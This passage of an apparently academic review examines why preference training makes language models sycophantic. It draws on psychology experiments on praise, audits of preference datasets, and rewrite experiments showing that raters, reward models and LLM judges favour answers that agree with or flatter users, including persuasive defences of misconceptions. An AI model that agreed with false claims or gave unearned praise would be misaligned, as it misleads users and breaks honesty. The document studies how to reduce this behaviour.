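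Swann, Griffin and colleagues (1987), in *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire*, measured both reactions in the same people. They recruited 106 students who had scored in the top or bottom fifth of a large class on a test of social self-confidence, and later dropped five who had become suspicious. Each student read aloud from a popular book about human behaviour while an evaluator supposedly watched through a soundproof one-way mirror. Five minutes later the student received a handwritten note that the experimenters had prepared in advance. It described the student as either socially self-confident and at ease with strangers, or uncomfortable and anxious around them.

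The confident students rated the favourable note far more accurate than the unfavourable one, with averages of 32.5 and 10.5 on a scale from 5 to 45. The doubtful students rated the unfavourable note more accurate, at 29.2 against 20.6. They also thought the critical evaluator was more competent, but they liked that evaluator less and, like the confident students, were in a worse mood after criticism than after praise.

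Splitting the averages that Swann and colleagues report in the same way as the two essay reviews gives the pull of praise (half the sum of the two groups' leads) and the pull of agreement with the student's self-view (half the difference):

| What the students rated | Lead of favourable note, confident students | Lead of favourable note, doubtful students | Pull of praise | Pull of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
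| Accuracy of the note | 22.0 | −8.6 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
| Own mood | 12.0 | 7.9 | 10.0 | 2.1 |
| Liking for the evaluator | 5.9 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 1.5 |

The rows use different scales, so only comparisons within a row mean much. Agreement affected judged accuracy more than twice as much as praise did. Praise affected mood nearly five times as much as agreement, whose effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Both affected liking for the evaluator, though praise mattered more.

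These figures probably understate the effect of agreement. The doubtful students averaged 46 on a test whose midpoint was 48, so they were doubtful only compared with their classmates. The confident students averaged 70. Criticism therefore matched the doubtful students' view of themselves less closely than praise matched the confident students' view. This mismatch may explain some of the apparent preference for praise, especially in the accuracy ratings.

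Two other experiments had similar results. *Self-Consistency, self-enhancement, and accuracy in reactions to feedback* gave 172 people feedback on an anagram test, which is closer to a review of someone's work. The results generally supported the split between how accurate people judged the feedback to be and how they felt about it. *Interpersonal attraction as a function of the accuracy of personal evaluations* (1969) also varied whether the feedback was accurate. Four confederates evaluated each participant, one for each combination of favourable or unfavourable with accurate or inaccurate. Participants liked the favourable evaluators better than the unfavourable ones and the accurate ones better than the inaccurate ones. People can therefore like praise and still care about accuracy. Some chatbot studies discussed later find a similar split between how people judge a response and how much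 they enjoy it.

The order of the questions also affected reported mood, but not the accuracy judgments. The favourable note led by 14.7 points when Swann and colleagues measured mood straight after the note, but by only 5.0 when students answered the accuracy questions first. The researchers could not tell whether the feelings had faded on their own or thinking about accuracy had dulled them.

### Praise from a computer

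The experiments above concern people's reactions to other people, real or invented. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) tested praise from a computer. Forty-one people worked with it on a cooperative task and received sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback. The flattery group knew that the compliments had nothing to do with their performance. Compared with the people who got generic feedback, they still felt better, thought they had performed better, and had a higher opinion of both the interaction and the computer.

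Belief-matching does not easily explain this. The compliments might have agreed with what some participants already thought of their performance, but participants had been told to treat them as uninformative. The simplest explanation is that they enjoyed the praise anyway. Fogg and Nass also report that flattery worked much like sincere praise, but with about 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two.

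In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz used an experiment on structured text conversations to challenge the view that people treat computers as they treat each other. The disagreement is especially important for implied approval. Fogg and Nass found that a compliment can be pleasant even if nobody means it, but to take a computer's agreement as approval, people must also infer that it likes them. If raters don't make that inference, approval will explain less of the belief-matching in chatbot ratings than Condon's results suggest.

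### From students to paid raters

The preference for agreement probably carries over best to people rating chatbot responses. It appeared in Byrne's experiments even when participants knew the stranger only from a page of questionnaire answers. Lord and colleagues' students showed it when judging written evidence, a task similar to comparing two chatbot responses. However, Byrne's questionnaires asked about opinions, so a stranger could agree with a participant without getting any facts wrong. These experiments didn't measure how much obvious error a rater would tolerate for the sake of agreement.

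The wording of the rater's task may matter as much as the responses. Anthropic asked its raters to choose the more helpful and honest reply. That sounds closer to Swann's questions about accuracy than to his questions about mood, so these raters should favour belief-matching over flattery. A customer who gives a thumbs-up immediately after a compliment may be reporting something closer to mood. A rater who has to check claims before choosing resembles the students who answered the accuracy questions first, and praise may influence her less. These are guesses based on a laboratory experiment in which each student saw only one note instead of choosing between two.

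Comparing replies side by side may weaken the effect of flattery. A compliment that seems natural on its own can look excessive beside a plain reply, and Gordon found that transparency changes how well ingratiation works. Raters also read hundreds of such compliments, whereas most of these experiments delivered praise only once. It is unclear whether raters would get used to the praise or tire of it.

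Outside raters judge praise that is meant for someone else. Researchers writing in Fortune (2016) summarise the workplace evidence that people tend to like those who ingratiate themselves with them, but observers tend to dislike the ingratiator. A contractor who reads a gushing reply to someone else's essay might therefore mark it down. But an office flatterer wants something, and his colleagues may resent him for it. Du and colleagues point out that a language model has no career to advance and usually flatters with no one else watching. A contractor may not resent a model in this way, and could then judge the compliment by whether she thinks the user deserved it.

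## Audits of existing preference data

Companies and researchers have published large collections of preference labels. To audit one, researchers ask a language model how the two responses in each pair differ, then check which differences predict the raters' choices. They can study tens of thousands of decisions this way with little effort, but they can't control how the responses differ. If the agreeing replies also tend to be warmer or more accurate, researchers can separate these features only statistically, and only if someone has labeled them.

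### Agreement as a predictor of choices

Sharma and colleagues audited HH-RLHF, the public collection of labels from Anthropic's raters. They sampled 15,000 pairs from the part of it that concerns helpfulness. For each pair, GPT-4 answered a list of questions, such as which response was more truthful, more polite or better written, and it could also call the pair a tie. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression:

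$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A has more of feature $i$, −1 if response B has more, and 0 if they tie. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much that feature sways raters when the responses tie on everything else. The formula has the same form as the split score in the theory section, with the weight on agreement in place of $m$.

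The Bayesian regression started by assuming that each weight had only about a 5% chance of being above 0.03 or below −0.03, then revised that assumption using the data. This starting assumption reduces the risk of mistaking noise for a pattern, but it also tends to make the estimates too close to zero.

On 1,000 held-out pairs, the regression predicted the rater's choice 71.3% of the time, compared with about 72% for a large preference model that Anthropic had trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, and raters also favoured truthful responses. A response that was ahead on one feature and tied on the rest was chosen at most about 56% of the time, about six percentage points above an even chance.

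That corresponds to a weight of about 0.24, well below the 0.6 in the earlier worked examples, but training could still make agreement noticeably more common. Suppose a model agrees with users in half its responses, and agreement has a weight of 0.24 and is unrelated to anything else raters value. Training to the optimum would raise agreement to 56% of responses with $\beta = 1$ and to 72% with $\beta = 0.25$.

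Sharma and colleagues refitted the regression six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and also tried removing one feature at a time. Agreement with the user's beliefs remained among the strongest predictors of raters' choices, although authoritativeness was a better predictor in some versions. The instructions given to GPT-4 described authoritative responses as confident or forceful and possibly lacking nuance. A preference for that tone could easily lead raters to choose a wrong answer without noticing the mistake, so this audit gives some support to undetected error, as well as belief-matching, as an explanation for sycophancy.

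The agreement label also covers more than belief-matching. GPT-4 judged which response agreed better with the "preferences, biases, and beliefs" the user had stated and, in a separate question, with those the user had implied. The regression couldn't reliably separate the effects of the two questions, so the researchers reported them together. If a user mentions that he is a vegetarian and one reply suggests a lentil curry, that reply agrees with his preferences, but he may choose it just because he can eat it.

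One advantage of HH-RLHF for studying belief-matching is that its raters wrote their own messages, so the beliefs expressed could be their own. Any opinions that raters only pretended to hold would weaken the effect.

### Praise without a label of its own

None of the 24 questions in the paper's appendix is about whether a response praises the user. For several related questions, GPT-4 judged which response was friendlier, more polite, more optimistic, more motivating or more empathetic. But a reply can be friendly without complimenting the user. The empathy question was about whether the reply showed an understanding of the user's emotional state, which a reply can do without endorsing that state, so emotional validation has no separate label either.

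If raters do enjoy praise but the data has no label for it, its effect will show up under other labels. Suppose again that 40% of responses both agree with the rater and praise her, 40% do neither, 10% only agree and 10% only praise. This time the raters care only about praise, with a weight of $p = 0.9$. A response that agrees will still beat one that doesn't in 63% of comparisons, because it is more likely to include praise. A regression that labels agreement but not praise would give agreement a weight of 0.52, although these raters don't value it.

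In the real regression, the labels for friendly and motivating replies would account for some of the effect of praise. Some would probably still be attributed to agreement, especially agreement with implied beliefs, since a person who submits a poem often implies that it is good. The regression's accuracy doesn't show how much, because if praise and agreement usually occur together, a label for one predicts choices nearly as well as labels for both.

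### Reassurance in replies to requests for advice

In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) labelled emotional validation directly. They define social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's face, in Goffman's sense. They designed their measures for personal advice, where there is often no correct answer to compare a response with.

The researchers applied four of these measures to 1,404 requests for advice from three preference datasets: PRISM (946), LMSys (359) and UltraFeedback (99). They used a language model to judge whether each response contained emotional validation, used indirect language, suggested only indirect action, or accepted the user's framing. Indirect action means coping without changing the situation, such as doing breathing exercises while in a bad relationship. They used a t-test to check whether preferred and rejected responses differed by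 more than chance would explain.

Preferred responses contained significantly more emotional validation and more indirect language than rejected responses. The two groups didn't differ significantly in indirect action or in accepting the user's framing.

Framing is the measure closest to belief-matching. In one of the paper's examples, a user who has had some bad falls and a near miss with a car while longboarding asks how to become more fearless. A reply that accepts the framing offers tips for courage, while one that challenges it says the fear is sensible. Raters seem to have rewarded comfort but not agreement, as we'd expect from a separate preference for emotional validation. If they had mainly wanted their assumptions confirmed, replies that accept the framing should have had an advantage.

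However, the test may have been too weak to detect a preference for agreement. On another set of advice questions, Cheng and colleagues found that language models accepted the user's framing in 90% of responses and offered emotional validation in 76%. If the rates in the preference data were similar and each request supplied one independent pair, only about 250 pairs would contain one response that accepted the framing and one that didn't, compared with about 510 for validation. The response that accepted the framing would have to win about 56% of those 250 pairs for the result to be significant. The largest effect in Sharma's regression was about that size, so the test could easily have missed a similar preference.

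The validation label also covers several things. The first version of *ELEPHANT* defines it as language that reassures the user and provides empathy without critique. The published version (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as validating the user's emotions and perspectives. "You're right to feel hurt, he was being selfish" affirms a feeling and also confirms a belief about somebody else.

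Praise again has no separate label, although it occurs in the researchers' own examples. The paper illustrates moral endorsement with a reply telling a user who left rubbish hanging in a tree that his intention to clean up was "commendable". It illustrates indirect language with a reply that begins by saying how great it is that the user recognises her progress. Raters who liked those replies may have liked them for the compliments.

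The published version also reports that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues' summary, the rate of social sycophancy was significantly higher in preferred than in rejected responses across four datasets, but the differences were small.

### Agreement that the user deserved

Raters often have a good reason to choose the agreeing reply, because the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta designed their audit around this problem. They define *inappropriate agreement* as going along with a user's claim, preference or view of himself when the model should have corrected, qualified or resisted it, so agreeing with a true claim doesn't count.

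The judge model, a version of Google's Gemini, first assessed how well evidence supported each claim in the user's message, labeling it valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, based on religion or values, or unverifiable. It then rated each response on a seven-step scale of agreeability, from strong challenge to explicit validation. Responses were flagged for inappropriate agreement if they failed to challenge a claim that needed correction, and for inappropriate pushback if they strongly challenged a valid one.

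The researchers used three datasets. HH-RLHF came from Anthropic's paid raters, and Chatbot Arena from a public site where users vote between answers, usually from two different models. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four responses, which the researchers split into pairs. After excluding conversations in which the user made no claim, they had 41,783 graded instances.

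Their main statistic is a margin, the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable. The last column below is calculated from the others and excludes ties.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin | Wins for the more agreeable response, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
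| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak, and the margins are small. But ties also shrink the margins, and we can't learn whether raters prefer agreement from pairs where both responses are equally agreeable. When one response was more agreeable, raters chose it 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. That is slightly more than the largest effect in Sharma's regression, though this audit didn't hold other features constant. In Community Alignment, raters showed almost no preference even when ties were excluded.

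The margins for the inappropriate agreement flags were even smaller, at +2.3 for HH-RLHF, +2.0 for Chatbot Arena and +0.1 for Community Alignment. Again, most pairs tied. In HH-RLHF, only one response had the flag in just about 15% of comparisons, and the flagged response won 58% of those.

Combining the two kinds of flag gives a rough way to separate the appeal of agreement from the appeal of being right. Suppose that agreeing with the user adds $m$ to a response's score and being right adds $q$. When the user is wrong, the agreeing response leads by $m - q$, and when the user is right, it leads by $m + q$. Half the sum of these leads is $m$, and half the difference is $q$. Applied to the published percentages, this gives:

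| Dataset | Wins for inappropriate agreement | Wins for inappropriate pushback | Pull of agreement ($m$) | Pull of being right ($q$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 41% | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 26% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 39% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

By this measure, HH-RLHF's raters rewarded agreement about equally whether or not it was justified, which would make sense if they seldom checked facts. Chatbot Arena's voters cared both about agreement and about whether it was justified, and they most disliked replies that wrongly challenged them.

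These estimates are crude because the flags aren't exact opposites. Only a strong challenge to a valid claim counts as inappropriate pushback, and strong challenges may also be rude, so some of the apparent preference for agreement could be a dislike of bluntness. In this calculation, $m$ also includes any praise or comfort that tends to accompany agreement. In the researchers' finer breakdown, preferences in HH-RLHF appear to depend more on whether the claim is valid. Among users who seemed open to criticism, the margin for agreeable responses was +13.9 when the claim was valid and +6.7 when it was invalid.

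Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that preference data teach models to flatter because raters generally like agreement. They also point out that a dataset full of valid claims could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to treat agreement itself as desirable. A preference model that can't detect false claims has little besides agreement on which to base its scores.

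### Claims about the user's own work

This audit also sorted claims by subject, which provides some indirect evidence about praise. The researchers treat claims about the user's actions and outputs, such as plans, decisions and creative work, separately from factual claims about the world. If raters enjoyed praise in addition to agreement, the margin should be larger when the claim concerns the user's own work. These are some of the margins they report:

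| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's actions or outputs | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's actions or outputs | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

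For valid claims, the subject made little difference to how much raters favoured agreement. HH-RLHF's raters favoured it very slightly more when the claim was about the user's own actions or outputs, and the other two groups favoured it slightly less. This is weak evidence against a strong separate preference for flattery, because accepting a claim about the user's actions, such as "I rewrote the introduction last night", doesn't necessarily compliment the user.

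The largest margins came from Chatbot Arena's moral and interpersonal claims. Voters there favoured agreement with invalid moral claims more strongly than agreement with valid factual ones. Many of these moral and interpersonal claims concern people the user is angry with. In one example, a tenant whose daughter fell ill from black mould plans to use multiple accounts to ruin the landlord's ratings. The agreeing reply also expresses sympathy for him, so a preference for emotional validation could explain the choice. Belief-matching could also explain it if people hold their grievances more firmly than their beliefs about geography.

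Users who signalled that they didn't want criticism showed a similar pattern. In Chatbot Arena, the margin for valid claims was +21.8 when the judge rated the user's openness as low and +13.4 when it was high. But the low-openness label covers both users who treat the matter as settled and users who are defensive or upset. Belief-matching predicts a stronger preference for agreement among people who are certain, and emotional validation predicts one among people who are upset, so the label combines the two groups we most want to compare.

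Claims about the self could provide a sharper test. In Community Alignment, raters favoured the less agreeable response to unsupported claims of this kind, with a margin of −7.7. Among annotators in the United States, the margin for contested claims about the self was −14.2, though this rests on only 267 comparisons, or about 89 original choices. These margins do not establish that raters resisted flattery, because the category includes both negative and positive beliefs about the user. If a user writes "I'm a hopeless writer," the flattering reply is the one that disagrees.

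As with the doubtful essay writer, belief-matching and flattery predict opposite choices for this user. But the published breakdown pools users who think too well of themselves with users who think too badly, so the negative margins could mean either that raters dislike grandiosity or that they like compliments. Sorting the existing claims by whether they are favourable to the user would help distinguish these explanations without new labels.

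### Who chose, and who labelled

The raters in these datasets had different roles. HH-RLHF's raters were crowdworkers who wrote the requests themselves as part of a paid job, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe them as simulating users and choosing as if they had written the requests. Chatbot Arena's voters were members of the public using an open site. The Meta researchers suggest that these voters may pick the response they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators, who were working on a project about diverse values, may judge more deliberately.

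This could explain why the margin moved in opposite directions in the two datasets as the stakes rose. The stakes are the harm that would follow if the user were wrong and the model agreed anyway. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, the margin rose from +7.8 to +16.3 in Chatbot Arena but fell from +12.5 to +2.9 in HH-RLHF. A person with a real health or money problem may badly want to hear that his plan is sound, while a paid rater who has made up the same problem can more easily prefer the cautious answer. If this is the reason, HH-RLHF understates how much ordinary users reward agreement on the subjects where it does the most harm.

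Community Alignment shows the smallest preference for agreement among the datasets, even though claims about the self appear in 37.0% of its examples, compared with 13.3% of HH-RLHF's and 9.8% of Chatbot Arena's. If raters generally enjoyed having their views of themselves affirmed, we would expect the opposite. But Community Alignment's raters, instructions and candidate responses also differed from those of the other datasets, so we can't attribute the result to any one of these differences.

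All three audits used language models for labelling, and these models make mistakes. Sharma and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels by hand and got similar results with Claude 2. Cheng and colleagues' judge matched the majority of three human annotators at least 83% of the time on every measure. The Meta judge matched a human majority on 275 of 299 test items. In all 24 disagreements, it flagged inappropriate agreement where the humans didn't, so it probably overstates how common such agreement is.

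Judging the preference data themselves was harder. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two other language models grade many of the same pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Any two of the three judges agreed on which response was more agreeable, or that the pair tied, only 54–61% of the time. The overall margins varied much less between judges. They ranged from +7.1 to +10.6 for HH-RLHF, from +8.6 to +10.2 for Chatbot Arena, and from +1.5 to +3.4 for Community Alignment.

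Random labelling errors tend to hide a preference, because they mix up the more agreeable responses with the less agreeable ones, so the true margins may be somewhat larger. Errors that all the judges share are a bigger concern. If language models tend to mistake a warm tone for agreement, for example, choices that raters made because they enjoyed the warmth would be counted as belief-matching. Adding more judges of the same kind wouldn't correct this.

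### Preference data beside other training data

Finding a preference in the labels doesn't show that those labels made a model sycophantic. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that much of the sycophancy comes from earlier stages of training. They studied three open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers had released a copy from each training stage. Before learning from preferences, these models go through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to imitate example answers.

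Yang and colleagues tested every copy for capitulation, agreement with a user's stated opinions and social sycophancy. After supervised fine-tuning, each model's score on each test was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest rise was in Tülu 3's agreement with opinions, from 84.8% to 92.0%. The other three were small rises for OLMo 3, one on each test.

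The researchers also found a pattern of activity inside each model that distinguishes agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing, and measured how strongly each training dataset evoked it. For two of the three models, preference data evoked the pattern about as strongly on average as supervised data did. But there was far more supervised data, and the four datasets that evoked the pattern most strongly in every model were all supervised.

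These scores measure opinion conformity better than they measure praise, because the researchers derived the pattern from questions in which a user describes himself, states an opinion on politics, philosophy or language technology, and asks the model to choose between two answers. A dataset full of compliments might not evoke the pattern. In preference training, a model also learns from the gap between preferred and rejected responses, which a dataset's average score doesn't measure.

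The results also do not fully rule out raters as a cause of sycophancy. The example answers for supervised fine-tuning can come from older assistants already trained on ratings, or from people who write what they expect a customer to like. In either case, a preference for agreement or praise could influence a new model before anyone compares two of its responses.

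## Response pairs that differ in agreement or praise

An audit can adjust only for labelled differences, but researchers can avoid much of this problem by making the pairs themselves. They take one answer, change a single feature and ask raters to choose between the two versions. In the split score from the theory section, everything the versions share cancels out. If they differ only in whether they agree with the rater, the gap $s_A - s_B$ is $m$, and a 65% win rate for the agreeing version means that $m$ is about 0.6. An unlabelled feature can't distort this estimate unless the edit introduced it.

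Edits often change more than the intended feature. A language model asked to make an answer more agreeable may also lengthen it, improve the grammar or drop a fact. The experimenter knows that the edit caused the raters' choices, but still has to find out what the edit changed.

### Agreeable rewrites of ordinary answers

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of this kind to study five features of chatbot prose, including sycophancy. They generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" GPT-4o answered each question and then rewrote its answer to be more agreeable.

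Comparing the rewrite with the original would have been risky, because rewriting also changes other features of the answer. The researchers therefore used a method called RATE, in which the model rewrites the answer a second time to remove the agreeable language. Raters then compared the two rewrites. Since GPT-4o produced both, the effects of any general polish should largely cancel out. But the plain version has no agreeable language, so it may be less warm than an ordinary chatbot answer.

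The raters came from Prolific, a site where researchers recruit paid participants. Three raters judged each pair, and the majority decided the result. Raters could call a tie and had to explain their choice in writing.

People chose the sycophantic version about 50% of the time. Four reward models, all trained on a public preference dataset called Skywork, chose it at a similar rate. Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75–85% of the time.

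### What the even split does and doesn't tell us

The edit mixed agreement with praise. Bharadwaj and colleagues define flattery as excessive agreement with the user, and they told GPT-4o to make answers more agreeable by, for example, "validating their perspective and mirroring their language". Their sample rewrite answers a question about the benefits of exercise. It opens with "You're absolutely right", although the user hasn't stated an opinion, and later compliments the user on "your insightful question". It also drops the plain version's reference to research, which may make it a worse answer.

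The rewrites may have been milder than the sample, because the researchers also told GPT-4o not to go over the top. They didn't explicitly tell it to change the answer's position. A reply could therefore sound more agreeable while still defending modern art, in which case the experiment tested an agreeable tone more than agreement itself. Whatever the proportions of agreement and gushing, we can't attribute the result to either one alone. A liking for agreement could even have cancelled out a dislike of gushing.

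The raters were also not the users being praised, so an even split is weak evidence about whether users enjoy praise. Nobody recorded the raters' own opinions of modern art. If half of them shared the user's opinion and half held the opposite one, a preference for belief-matching would produce a 50% win rate however strong it was.

The raters' disagreements fit this possibility. Bharadwaj and colleagues calculated an agreement rate that counts a unanimous pair as 1 and a two-to-one pair as two-thirds. For sycophancy, the rate was 74.1% across the 85 pairs left after they removed ties and split votes. Three raters choosing at random would average 75%. So either the raters had little preference between the versions, or they had real preferences that conflicted with one another.

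The comparison could also have missed a modest average preference. With 85 pairs, chance alone can easily move the result by 11 percentage points in either direction. If each rater had a 56% chance of choosing the sycophantic version, as with the largest effect in Sharma's regression, the majority would choose it on about 59% of pairs, still within that margin. Having to justify each choice may also have weakened raters' preference for a pleasant tone, much as first answering questions about accuracy seemed to weaken the effect of praise on mood among Swann's students.

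### Why the judges' preference matters

LLM judges clearly favoured the sycophantic versions, even though the researchers had asked them only which response was better. This is a problem for developers who use such judges in place of people. Suppose half of a model's replies have this agreeable tone, and a preference model learns to give them an 80% chance of winning, in line with the judges' choices. Training to the optimum would raise their share to 80% with $\beta = 1$ and to over 99% with $\beta = 0.25$. Labels that split evenly, as the human raters' did, would leave their share at half.

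An LLM judge presumably doesn't enjoy a compliment to someone else. It may favor agreeable answers because it has learned that people like them, or because it mistakes an agreeable tone for helpfulness. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that training can increase flattery or validation without any rater enjoying it at that stage.

The reward models chose sycophantic versions about as often as people did, but disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. A coin toss would disagree on 50%, so the reward models were only somewhat better than chance at predicting which sycophantic answers people would like.

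Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models by retraining them on 500 extra pairs in which the sycophantic answer always lost. The models then chose sycophantic answers 7.9 percentage points less often, but their disagreement with people rose to 44.4%. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers attribute the extra disagreement to overcorrection, because even before retraining these models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did.

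### Persuasive agreement against correction

Sharma and colleagues built pairs of responses that take opposite positions. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half from TruthfulQA (a test of common falsehoods) and a podcast that debunks health fads. GPT-4 generated the rest, and one of the researchers checked them. In each prompt, a user states a misconception as a belief and asks for comment.

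To make the agreeing answers persuasive, the researchers told a model trained only to be helpful to write a subtle and convincing paragraph supporting the false claim, while avoiding obvious untruths. It wrote 4,096 versions, and a preference model chose the best one. The same language model wrote corrections that explained why the user was wrong, but the paper does not describe a similar selection step for them. The researchers also wrote corrections without explanations themselves, such as "I don't think that's right."

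The preference model for Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. The agreeing answer was a polished paragraph, while the bare correction only contradicted the user. The agreeing answer usually lost to a correction that included an explanation, and it came close to winning half the time only on the hardest misconceptions, at 45%. The lack of an explanation therefore accounts for much of the 95% figure, and the second comparison is the better measure of a preference for agreement.

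The preference model could also fail to choose a correction when one was available. For each misconception, the researchers had it choose the best of 4,096 answers from the model they had told to deceive. About 75% of the answers it chose for the hardest misconceptions failed to refute the claim. Always choosing a truthful answer when there was one would have reduced that to about 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the preference model chose an answer that didn't refute the claim over one that did. Some of the rejected answers may have been clumsy, however, since the model that wrote them was supposed to support the misconception.

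In the human test, five crowd-workers judged each pair of answers, making 1,330 comparisons in all. One answer agreed with a misconception, and the other corrected it with an explanation. The crowd-workers saw the prompt and both answers, and Sharma and colleagues told them not to check facts elsewhere. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

### Error or belief?

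The crowd-workers were rating responses addressed to someone else, so neither flattery nor the user's stated belief could sway them directly. A few might have sided with the user out of politeness, but they more likely missed the flaw in a skilful argument or held the misconception themselves.

Both explanations predict more mistakes on harder items. Suppose raters have only a preference for belief-matching, with $m = 0.6$, and 10% of them believe an easy misconception while 50% believe a hard one. The agreeing answer then wins 38% of comparisons on the easy item and 50% on the hard one. It wins the same shares if no rater has any prior belief, 23% spot the flaw in the easy item's argument and choose the correction, nobody spots the flaw in the hard one, and everyone who sees no flaw picks at random.

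The difficulty levels can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't measure what the raters believed. The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels by the probability Claude 2 gave that each was true. They call this an imperfect proxy for how likely a person is to believe the claim, and defend it by noting that people chose the correction less often at higher levels. But people might also do this if the claims at higher levels were just harder to check. Claude 2 also gave 76% of the claims a probability below 1%, so most of the levels separate claims that it was almost certain were false.

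Both explanations seem to apply, depending on the misconception. The hardest level includes the claim that Georgia produces the most peaches in the United States, which many Americans probably believe already, and the claim that "probability density at a given point can never exceed one", about which few crowd-workers are likely to have had an opinion. Belief-matching would be a natural explanation for a preference for agreement on the peach claim, but undetected error would be more likely on the probability density claim.

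Sharma and colleagues warn that a few of the hardest misconceptions may be true. One is the claim that the Weight Watchers programme is "sensible and long-standing". The programme dates from the 1960s, and whether it is sensible is partly a matter of opinion. A crowd-worker who preferred the answer agreeing with this claim would not obviously be wrong.

Another experiment gives some evidence that outsiders' own beliefs affect their judgments. In *I understand your perspective* (2026), annotators read a post from an online debating forum and said whether they agreed with it. They then read two counter-arguments, one by a person and one by GPT-3.5, said whether they agreed with either, and chose the one more likely to change the poster's mind. For 37 of the 42 posts in one group, annotators chose the counter-argument they also agreed with. The researchers suggest that this may be a bias. But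 the annotators gave their opinions of the counter-arguments after reading them, so the strength of an argument could explain both their agreement and their choice.

Asking the crowd-workers beforehand whether each claim was true would have helped to separate the two explanations at little cost.

### Varying agreement, praise and judge

Neither experiment separates a preference for agreement from a preference for praise. Bharadwaj and colleagues changed both together, while Sharma and colleagues changed the position and the facts without deliberately varying praise. In both, the raters were not the supposed writers of the prompts. A better experiment would vary agreement and praise independently, and have both the prompt's writer and an outsider judge the same replies.

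The author would first privately record an opinion on a contested question, such as whether young children should have homework, and then write a message about it in her own words. She would compare replies that agree or disagree with her, each with and without a compliment. Later, an outsider who had also recorded an opinion beforehand would judge the same pairs. Neither position on a contested question is plainly wrong, so undetected errors would have less influence on the choices.

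A compliment can improve a reply for reasons other than flattery. It may make the prose friendlier, for example. Comparing the author's ratings with an outsider's helps separate these effects. Let $p$ again be the weight the author gives to praise, and let $h$ be the weight the outsider gives it. The weight $h$ is positive if outsiders reward politeness on the author's behalf and negative if they find the compliment embarrassing. The difference $p - h$ is an estimate of how much weight praise gains from being addressed to the person judging it.

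With $m = 0.6$, $p = 0.9$ and $h = 0$, the preferences make these predictions when each is the only one present:

| Who judges | Agreeing reply beats disagreeing reply: belief-matching | The same comparison: flattery | Praising reply beats plain reply: belief-matching | The same comparison: flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author | 65% | 50% | 50% | 71% |
| An outsider with the author's opinion | 65% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
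| An outsider with the opposite opinion | 35% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

"Agreeing" here means agreeing with the author. Both replies in the agreement comparison are plain, and both replies in the praise comparison take the same position. The table leaves out implied approval, which would make authors favour the agreeing reply more strongly than outsiders who share their opinion do. The experiment would therefore also test Condon's explanation.

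The compliment should be about something on which the user has made no claim, so that it doesn't also express agreement. In a discussion of homework, for example, the reply could compliment the user's curiosity. Most of the excessive praise that *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) identified was for the outcome of the user's work, which would be a poor choice here because telling a confident writer that her essay is superb also agrees with her. Replies without praise would need a neutral sentence of the same length, so that the effect of praise isn't confused with the effect of length.

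Such replies can be written. To test models, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* constructed examples in which agreement and praise occur separately and together. It deliberately made all the praise excessive, because there is no objective standard for when a compliment is deserved.

Several recent studies include parts of the proposed design. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 outsiders read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot. The ratings separated into three related factors: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Obsequiousness, which includes excessive flattery, was associated with unfavourable perceptions of the chatbot and excitement with favourable ones, while the pattern for agreement was mixed. This suggests that outsiders can tell agreement from flattery and may dislike the flattery, which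 would make $h$ negative. However, the conversations that differed in sycophancy varied agreement and flattery together, and readers who already disliked a chatbot may have been quicker to call it a flatterer. Rehani and colleagues also didn't ask the users for their ratings. The scale's questions would still be useful for checking that an added compliment makes a reply seem more flattering without making it seem to agree more.

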